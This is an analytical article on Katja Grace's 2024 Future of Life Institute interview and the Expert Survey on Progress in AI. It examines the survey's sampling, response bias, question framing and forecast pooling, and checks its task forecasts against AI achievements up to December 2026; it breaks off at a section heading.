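# Katja Grace's 2024 Future of Life Institute interview on the largest survey of AI researchers

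## The interview and the survey it discusses

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires in which AI researchers forecast when machines will reach various abilities, and how good or bad the results might be for humanity. In the October 2023 round, 2,778 researchers answered, more than in any earlier survey of the field that its organisers knew of. Katja Grace, who has led every round, discussed this one with the podcast host Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, published on 14 March 2024. The survey is no longer the largest, as O'Donovan and colleagues had run one that was 53% larger by October 2025, when Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the ESPAI's methods.

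Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. On her website, *Katja Grace*, she describes it as a long-running project on the empirical and conceptual questions behind AI forecasting. Its researchers take a question too large to answer directly, such as whether AI will suddenly leap ahead of people, and split it into smaller questions until one has a factual answer. Grace told Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that one such question was whether fairly good cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney's. She said AI Impacts leaned towards historical projects partly because her own background was in human ecology and philosophy, not machine learning.

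Docker works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It makes grants, runs educational outreach, and campaigns within the United Nations, the US government and European Union institutions. According to the institute's *Gus Docker* profile, he studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen.

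Host and guest lean the same way on the central question. Grace argues in public that advanced AI could end humanity. *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (Grace, 2026) recommends a podcast that the NPR journalist Ben Bradford made from her case, with a contribution from a member of the institute. This shared leaning is a reason to take her numbers from the published paper, where anyone can check the wording of the questions, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

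The Future of Life Institute's recording lasts about 68 minutes, and the first 18 cover the surveys themselves. Docker and Grace then discuss what AI will look like in 20 years. At 22:43 they turn to the researchers' forecasts of extinction, which they discuss for about seven minutes. They then spend less than two minutes on slowing down AI development and two and a half on AI "arms races". At 34:00 they turn to the risks on which respondents agreed most, then to whether high hopes and dire concerns go together, and at 42:00 to intelligence explosions. Every topic up to this point except arms races matches a block of questions in the survey.

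The last third of the conversation moves away from the questionnaire. It starts with discontinuous progress at 45:37, followed by ten minutes on the effects of AI crossing the human-level threshold, the longest topic after the surveys. Shorter passages on what AI learns from human culture and on scaling come next, and the final three minutes cover what people should do.

The institute's page for the episode has a summary and these timestamps but no transcript. Grace gave her views on several of the later topics in other interviews in 2021 and 2022.

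### Grace on arms races, sudden jumps and the human-level threshold

In a 2022 interview, Grace was preparing an answer to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had set out reasons against slowing AI down. One common reason is that a rival would get there first. Grace doubted that the situation was an arms race. The usual arms race, she said, is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by building more weapons whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither built any. This holds only if winning is worthwhile. If the winner's own creation may kill the winner, building more is no longer always the best move. She allowed that in more complicated models a country should sometimes race, but thought that often it should not. The point became closely associated with her. The *Media* page of her website lists a 2023 Vox article headlined "Katja Grace wants you to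 stop thinking of AI as an arms race".

The strength of this argument depends on how likely the disaster is and how much a slower pace would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible still faces the ordinary dilemma. In the same interview, Grace put the probability that AI destroys the world at about 7%, and said her main source of optimism was that the AI safety community might be mistaken about how bad things are. A government that feared defeat by a rival more than a risk of that size could still choose to race. At Grace's figure, then, those who want to race bear the burden of proof, but the argument does not rule out racing.

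Discontinuous progress is easy to confuse with an intelligence explosion. A discontinuity is a single large jump ahead of the previous trend, from whatever cause, while an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. AI Impacts has looked for discontinuities in the history of other technologies, and keeps a list of arguments for and against a jump at around the human level. The first chess programs played at roughly amateur level, and it took something like 50 years of gradual improvement to beat every human. Grace told Filan in 2021 that other narrow skills often took decades too, though she had not gone through them systematically, whereas people often expect AI to pass the best humans very quickly after reaching mediocre human performance at a task.

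If that pattern held for AI in general, society would have years in which machines were useful and visibly improving before they surpassed everyone. But people did the research in all of Grace's historical cases, including the decades of chess programming, so the pattern may not hold if AI systems take over the research.

Also in 2022, Grace described how reaching human-level AI could change the distribution of thinking power. So far each person has had one brain's worth of cognitive labour to use, which has kept that resource more evenly spread than most others. Human-level AI would add an enormous new supply, and much of it could go to one person, one company or a narrow set of goals. AI would also bring new agents into the world, something like alien minds with aims of their own. Grace saw the greatest danger in the two changes combined, with much of the new thinking power serving the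 new agents.

### The survey series and its funding

Grace and four co-authors ran the first survey in 2016, writing to people who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. She told Filan that the survey was meant to find out what specialists thought and to create common knowledge. Anyone who wanted to show that AI researchers took these possibilities seriously could cite a large survey, where previously they might have had to cite a blog post naming several who did. Altmetric, a company that tracks attention to research, ranked the resulting paper the 16th most discussed of 2017.

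The 2022 round had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. In 2023 Grace's team invited authors from six publication venues, and 15% of those they reached took part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that round as a near-identical rerun of its predecessors, which makes comparison over time possible. A fourth round followed in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts listed its results as "coming soon". Grace told TIME in *Katja Grace* (2024) that she does not enjoy running the survey but believes people would be more wrong about researchers' opinions without it, because the loudest few on Twitter give quite a different picture.

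*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results in a preprint about ten weeks before the interview. The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared under the same title in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025 and covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The team preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, and has made the anonymised answers and the full set of questions public. The authors note that the fieldwork followed an eventful year in which ChatGPT had appeared and two widely signed letters on AI safety had circulated, one of them the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments.

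The grantmakers Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project. Grace addressed the suspicion that the survey might be slanted to please them in the AI Impacts FAQ. She wrote that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little need to court funders. She added that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, at $50 each, to reduce bias in who answers, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on this and then reintroduce bias. This is a fair answer to the charge that funders bought particular results. Funding can also influence which questions a survey includes, but readers can at least judge that directly from the public questionnaire.

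### What the researchers answered

Grace and colleagues asked respondents about two milestones at which machines outperform people at everything. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. For both, they told respondents to leave aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents also had to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted, so most people could still have jobs when either milestone is reached.

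Summaries tend to omit these conditions. TIME wrote of machines outperforming humans in "almost every task", a lower standard than the survey's. It also wrote of AI replacing every working individual, although the forecast was about what machines could do, not what employers would do with them. And it reported that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, though 70% wanted it to have more priority.

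The team estimated that the questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes. To cover many topics in that time, they sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so a low response count does not mean that people skipped a question. The HLMI forecast comes from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast from 774. Before giving their forecasts, the FAOL group had to consider four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable. For every milestone, half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years and the other half gave years for set probabilities, and this difference in wording changed the answers considerably.

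A separate set of questions covered 39 narrower tasks. Each person saw four, chosen at random, so each task received about 250 estimates. Some tasks came from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, or writing a novel good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. The team kept all the 2016 tasks, including any that machines could arguably do already. Seven tasks were new in 2023, including wiring a house, replicating a machine learning paper and solving a long-standing mathematical problem without human help.

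Respondents had to say when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any laboratory would. This makes the forecasts harder to check. When a machine performs a task, the task is feasible and probably has been for some months. But a task that no machine has performed may also have been feasible all along, if nobody with enough money tried it. It is therefore easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early.

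Other blocks covered the researchers' own areas of work, the traits of AI systems in 2043, eleven worrying scenarios, and the priority of safety research. Everyone was asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run. A block on the intelligence explosion presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the chances were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Most of these researchers evidently thought a very fast takeoff was possible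 but did not expect one.

The table gives the main results for the three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare. The dates come from pooled forecasts, which the team made by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. In the latest round, the pooled forecasts also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. The HLMI date was two years earlier than in the 2022 round, although TIME reported a shift of a decade. The worst category for HLMI's long-run effect was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

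| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which FAOL has a 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome from HLMI | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents who wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

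## Who answered the survey, and whether they represent the field

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Messages to 1,607 addresses failed, which left 18,459. Of the people invited, 3,270 opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question. That is 15% of the people with working addresses, or 13% of the original list.

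Before inviting everyone, the team tested whether payment would raise the response rate. According to AI Impacts, they put the addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. Both groups were invited on 11 October. The paid group responded at a "substantially higher" rate over the next few days, and the team decided to pay everyone, including those first offered nothing. The paper does not report the two rates, so readers cannot tell how much payment contributed to the final response rate of 15%. Fifty dollars for about 15 minutes also means more to a doctoral student than to a professor, so the payment may have tilted the sample towards junior researchers.

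Everyone else got an invitation on 15 October and up to four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because the team did not want people's opinions about risk to influence whether they took part. But the emails also included some of the authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so recipients could have found out that the survey asked about extinction. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different affiliations and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI. She wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ that these seemed to make no systematic difference to response rates, though the test was rough because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time.

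Of the people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. They could see three pages at most, and only the third mentioned human extinction. If all 492 left because they thought the danger negligible, counting them would lower the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from 38% to about 32%. Later drop-outs matter less, since 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace calculated that if the missing answers all belonged to the least worried people, the medians on the extinction questions would still be 5%.

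### What a 15% response rate allows

A 15% response rate is ordinary for a large online survey. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. The larger O'Donovan survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. The 15% rate is therefore not a sign that the team recruited poorly, but it doesn't show whether the people who answered think like the people who didn't.

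Without assumptions about the non-respondents, the share of everyone contacted who holds a given view could fall anywhere in a very wide range. If *p* is the share of respondents who hold the view and *q* the share of non-respondents who do, the overall share is 0.15*p* + 0.85*q*. With the 38% above as *p*, the overall share is about 6% if no non-respondent holds the view and about 91% if they all do. A bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. With 2,778 respondents, the error from random sampling is already only about two percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the 85% who did not respond.

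The ends of the range are not believable. A figure of 6% would require every worried researcher to have answered, but only about one in ten of the others. In an online discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, asked how large the bias might be in numbers. Suppose worried researchers are *k* times as likely to respond as the others. If a share *p* of respondents are worried, the share among everyone contacted is *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)). For the 38% figure, a *k* of 1.5 gives 29%, a *k* of 2 gives 23%, and a *k* of 3 gives 17%, so even a strong selection effect would leave a sizeable minority of the field seriously worried.

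The survey's best-known number, the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome, is more sensitive to who responded. The median reached 5% because 58% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 5% chance. If such people were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up only half of those contacted, and if the difference were any larger, the true median would be below 5%. Judging whether a difference of that size is plausible requires other evidence about who responded.

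### How respondents differed from non-respondents

Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to find, or sometimes guess, their sex, region, citations, the year they started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. The table shows the main gaps in participation alongside what the survey found about each group's opinions.

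| Group | Participation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
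| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI earlier and gave a median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment of 10% |

(In the preprint, Grace and colleagues compared all four groups with the base rate. At a response rate of 15%, the choice changes the first two figures by only a few points.)

Participation gaps of this size are common in surveys, and they distort the results only if the under-represented group would answer differently. Industry researchers were the most under-represented group, yet their median answer on extinction matched that of academics. Women did answer differently, but they are only about a tenth of the field, so weighting their answers correctly would change the results little.

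Response rates and answers both differed most clearly by region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and in all three rounds they expected it significantly earlier than those who studied in North America. The Asia group made up 39% of the people whose region the team could use in the HLMI forecast. If the 84% figure applies to them, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for this would bring the forecast forward by less than a year. This is a crude estimate, because many people who study in Asia later work elsewhere. Still, as Grace points out in the FAQ, the correction moves the results towards earlier dates and higher risk, which is the opposite of what critics expect.

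The paper concludes that seniority had "little effect," which fits some measures better than others. Among respondents with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the overall 58%. The share fell more steadily with time in the field, from 54% of those with five or more years in their current field to 51% with ten or more and 48% with twenty or more, so the median among the longest-serving researchers was slightly below 5%. These groups overlap, so the gap between newcomers and veterans must be wider than the figures suggest. The team found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on the predicted HLMI date, but it tested this on groups of about 35 to 65 people, too few to reveal a moderate difference.

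The invitation list had also grown since 2022, when the team wrote only to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, but the 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between the two rounds did not come from this change. Authors at NeurIPS and ICML differed from those at the four added venues by three months on the date of HLMI, and by less than seven months on nearly all the individual tasks and occupations. The exceptions were playing every Atari game (about four and a half years), telephone banking (just over one year) and FAOL (about six years).

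All these checks are limited because sex, employer and citations turned out to be poor predictors of opinion. A sample that matched the field perfectly on each of them could still contain too many worried people within every group. To detect this, the team would need to compare the opinions of respondents and non-respondents, but non-respondents have not given theirs.

### Prior interest in the subject, and an error in the paper

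A more direct check is how much respondents had already thought about the subject. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The questionnaire gave "This has been a particular interest of mine" as an example of what "a great deal" meant. Nearly all professional AI safety researchers would choose that answer, so Grace takes 10.3% as a rough upper limit on their share of the sample.

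She then looked only at people who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is the team's best evidence against a large bias, because people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to let their opinion on it decide whether they take a survey.

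One table in the paper seems to undermine this, but it conflicts with the table after it. In the first table, 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the impacts gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If that were right, people interested in the subject would be far more worried, and over-representing them would be a serious problem. But in the second table, the median for respondents who had thought more is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict, with 41% of answers above 10% but a median of 15%. Both tables appeared in the January 2024 preprint and again in the journal.

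The 71% and the 41% were most likely swapped. Switching them back removes both contradictions and is consistent with the totals. About 1,020 of the 2,704 people who answered the question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The group that had thought most has 1,113 members, and 71% of them is about 790 people. Another 210 or so come from the 621 who had thought little. That leaves about 20 of the roughly 970 respondents in the middle group, or 2%, while the groups on either side are at 34% and 71%. With 41% in place of 71%, the middle group is at about 37%, between the rates of the other two groups, as expected. The anonymised answers are public, so the team could confirm this quickly and correct the table.

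With the figures exchanged, prior thought makes a modest difference. Among respondents who had thought little about the subject, 34% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% of those who had thought most. Their median answers to the direct questions about extinction were 5% and 9%, respectively. Even if nobody in the field had thought much about the subject, the headline share would fall only from 38% to 34%, assuming that non-respondents who had thought little resemble respondents who had thought little. Opinions may still have influenced who in that group responded, but it is hard to see why that influence would be strong.

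### Critics of the sample

A widely repeated objection to the 2022 round is that the question behind its best-known claim had a response rate of only 4%, as Mathias Sundin argued in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. The two extinction questions in that round had 149 and 162 answers. In the FAQ, Grace answers this kind of objection by saying that the team put these questions to only a random subset of respondents. A random subset is noisier than the full group but no more biased, so the relevant response rate for 2022 is 17%, the share of people who took part. Her other defence, that almost nobody drops out, is weaker for 2022, when 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023.

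A commenter in the same discussion as Christiano objected to how the money was spent. The commenter put the payments to respondents at about $138,000, and suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and paying each respondent $100. That would cost less unless more than about 35% of those invited took part. It is sound advice for the headline questions, where a higher response rate would be worth more than extra respondents. It suits the rest of the questionnaire less well, because a sample of 1,000 would cut the number of estimates for each task from about 250 to about 90. Grace accepts part of the point, and lists paying some people much more than $50, to see whether the answers change, as one way the team could still measure bias.

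The survey's most prominent critics spoke to Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), about three weeks after the preprint appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to take part because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The demographic checks cannot detect whether senior researchers like him stayed out because of their opinions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part but later regretted it, calling the questions about extinction "baseless speculation". His answers are in the data, so the sample includes at least one sceptic. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

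It is unclear how common Dietterich's reason is. In 2024 the team provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands of invitations, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI, and the other to long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace thinks the effect would be small even if a tenth of non-respondents stayed away for such reasons. She is right about the 38% figure, which would fall to about 35% if a tenth of non-respondents all rejected the view and the rest resembled respondents.

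The magazine also raised the project's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy, one of the survey's funders, promotes the movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for AI. Grace replied that a complaint about her team being effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". But she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that views within AI Impacts varied more than people think. These links could affect who responds, if researchers who distrust the movement recognise the organisers' names and delete the email, but none of this shows that the funders changed any answers.

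Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the choice of venues. The team had tripled the number of venues since 2022, to six, but still left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Respondents from the old and new venues agreed closely, but this doesn't resolve her objection because all six venues are mainly technical. Mitchell had received an invitation and ignored it, as she usually does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey would therefore attract more junior people. The citation figures support her suspicion about who took part, and the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

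## How the wording changed the timeline forecasts, and how they have fared

The team asked about dates in two ways and let chance decide which version each respondent saw. The fixed-probabilities framing supplies a probability and asks for a time: in how many years will HLMI have a 50% chance of being feasible? The fixed-years framing supplies a time and asks for a probability: how likely is HLMI within 20 years? Either way, respondents gave three answers per milestone, for chances of 10%, 50% and 90% or for periods of 10, 20 and usually 50 years. (For HLMI the longest period was 40 years, because of a slip in 2016 that the team kept for consistency.)

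Two large random groups gave different forecasts, even though both versions of the question ask for points on the same curve. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years group after 34 years, in 2057. The fixed-years group also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The team does not know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

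The gap already appears in the raw answers, as Adamczewski (2024) showed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts. The median respondent said 20 years when asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI. The other group was asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, and its median answer was 30%.

A later survey suggests that the effect may depend on what is being forecast. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) used both framings in May 2024 to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience. It found no significant difference between the framings after fitting curves to the answers. But the researchers' raw answers still implied a later date when they were asked for probabilities. When asked for dates, they gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance. When asked for probabilities,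 they gave medians of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% around 2070.

Dreksler and colleagues warn that their fixed-probabilities group's forecasts may be too early because people in that group could not answer "never". This cannot have made the ESPAI's forecasts too early, because its respondents could write "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years.

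### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A larger gap, of 69 years, separates the 50% dates for HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. The gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022. Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show the gap in both framings.

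| Question put to respondents | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People forecasting FAOL could allow for a war or a ban on research. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that disruption would prevent it altogether. Then disruption would have to be 80% likely to explain the whole gap between a 50% chance of HLMI and a 10% chance of FAOL. It is hard to believe that the typical respondent thought disruption that likely in the next 50 years.

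The questions about single jobs are a more likely explanation. The FAOL group had to date the "last job" they had named, so they could hardly date the automation of all jobs any earlier. The HLMI group wasn't asked to do this. But the order of questions can't be the whole explanation, because in the paper's chart surgeons and AI researchers both become automatable after 2050, later than HLMI, even though HLMI covers both surgery and AI research.

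In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of jobs and tasks differently, imagining physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The answers give this little support. When respondents named jobs they expected to be among the last automated, the largest group was in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Respondents also forecast that retail sales, which involves plenty of physical work, could be automated within ten years.

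The preprint also suggests that some people took FAOL to require employers to adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models, makes the same mistake when it states that FAOL requires "economic deployment". That report was fact-checked, so researchers hurrying through a 16-minute questionnaire could easily have made the mistake too.

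Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. They could find out more by giving everyone the "no disruption" clause and asking a random half of respondents about single jobs before HLMI. Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the preprint, and seven gave a date for human-level performance. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

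### How individual answers became one forecast

The team fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its timescale, so it can match any two of a person's answers but usually not all three. The team chose the curve with the smallest total squared error in the probabilities. It then averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves for each year. The headline forecast is the date when this average reaches 50%.

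The curve fitting badly distorts some people's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor, but when he replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, the pooled forecast barely changed.

The averaging matters more. Suppose two people both have exponential curves, the simplest kind of gamma curve, so that the chance of the event within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the person's median. If one median is 10 years and the other is 90, the average of the medians is 50 years. But after 25 years the first person's curve is at about 82% and the second's is at about 18%, so the average of the curves is about 50%. The pooled median is therefore about 25 years, which is much closer to the earlier forecast.

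The slower forecaster dominates the far end of the pooled curve, which takes about 209 years to reach 90%, compared with 33 years for the first person's own curve. An averaged forecast thus gets its early start from the respondents who expect the shortest timelines and its long tail from those who expect the longest.

The survey's pooled forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the survey, although the median respondent put a 10% chance five years out in one framing and ten years out in the other. Adamczewski calculates that the team's method does not give FAOL an 80% chance until 2843.

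He prefers to take the median height of the curves at each year and to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, so 2073 is not a correction of 2047, but analysing the same answers differently can move the headline date by 26 years.

### Why the change since 2022 is more reliable than the dates

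The 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023 can be informative even if neither date is, because both rounds asked the same questions, split respondents between the same two framings and averaged the answers in the same way. If the method makes every forecast ten years too late, the difference between the rounds is still correct. If it doubles every waiting time, it distorts the size of the change but not its direction.

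The change is also too large to come from the mix of framings. Even the slower group in 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years the two groups combined had expected in 2022. Among people who saw the fixed-probabilities version, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), excluding the most extreme answers.

The change was in researchers' opinions, though, and people can overreact to a year of exciting news. Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average change was one year. Compared with 2016, researchers gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks, even though their forecast for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier.

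### The forecasts against events

The 2016 forecasts have had the longest time to be tested. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked how many of the narrow tasks had been done by March 2023. Respondents had expected nine, and he counted ten. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, or 0.21 in his other version of the report. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Making every forecast timeline 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened the score. He counted only public achievements, so laboratories may have been further ahead.

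Forecasts that do well on average can still be far off on single tasks. The 2016 respondents expected a machine to match shop staff at folding laundry by about 2022, which was too early.

Almost any error visible in the 2023 survey's forecasts by December 2026 must be a date that was too late, because many of the 50% dates have not arrived and so cannot yet be shown to be too early. Some milestones should arrive before their 50% dates even if the forecasts are good, because, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains, a good 50% date should be too early about as often as it is too late. The table shows where some of the milestones stand. Its ranges come from the order of tasks in the paper's chart and AI Impacts' date of about 2030 for a bestselling novel.

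| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Done, so the forecast was too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2030–2033 | Done, so the forecast was too late |
| Find and patch a security flaw | 2030–2033 | Done, so the forecast was too late |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | By 2028 | Done, so the forecast was slightly late |
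| Fold laundry | By about 2030 | Not yet due |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not yet due |

The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. Respondents estimated when a machine, given a list of long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, would solve one "without more input from humans". In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

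The condition about human input is harder to judge. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, people supplied part of the idea. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came in November with the help of AI, is a stronger case. According to Anthropic's account, included in *Q* (2026), a collection of quotations from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. On that evidence, the forecast was about 24 years too late.

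Under the respondents' forecast, this was clearly unlikely but not impossible. An exponential curve with a median of 27 years gives about a 7% chance of success within the first three years, though the real pooled curve has a different shape.

The milestone for the Putnam contest, a notoriously hard exam for undergraduates, was met earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, against 90 for the best human. The model used a great deal of computing power, but the survey required only that AI perform as well as the best entrants.

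The fine-tuning milestone required a system to download an existing model and improve its score on a chosen benchmark without help. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one processor to do this with small open models. The best agents raised the scores substantially. They did not match the developers' own tuned versions, but the milestone does not require that.

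The security milestone requires AI to find and patch a flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users. AI's ability to find flaws is better documented than its ability to patch them. METR quotes Anthropic's description of prompting its Mythos Preview model with a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." At the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in open-source software and supplied 11 patches. Teams had built those systems for this task, but the survey did not require a general-purpose model.

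Progress on physical tasks has been slower. The list *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* cites Google DeepMind's November 2026 results for Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots. It could tie a bow on a gift box, and its success rate at packing pastries with tongs rose from 5% to 100%. These results show gains in dexterity, but neither shows a robot folding clothes as fast as a shop worker, let alone wiring a house from a one-sentence instruction.

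The respondents also expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved the unsolved mathematics problem, but it solved the problem first. The wording is unlikely to explain this error, because both questions used the same format. The error does not show that HLMI will come early by a similar margin, because HLMI requires every task. Its date depends on whichever tasks take AI longest to master, and those may well be physical.

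### Newer forecasts

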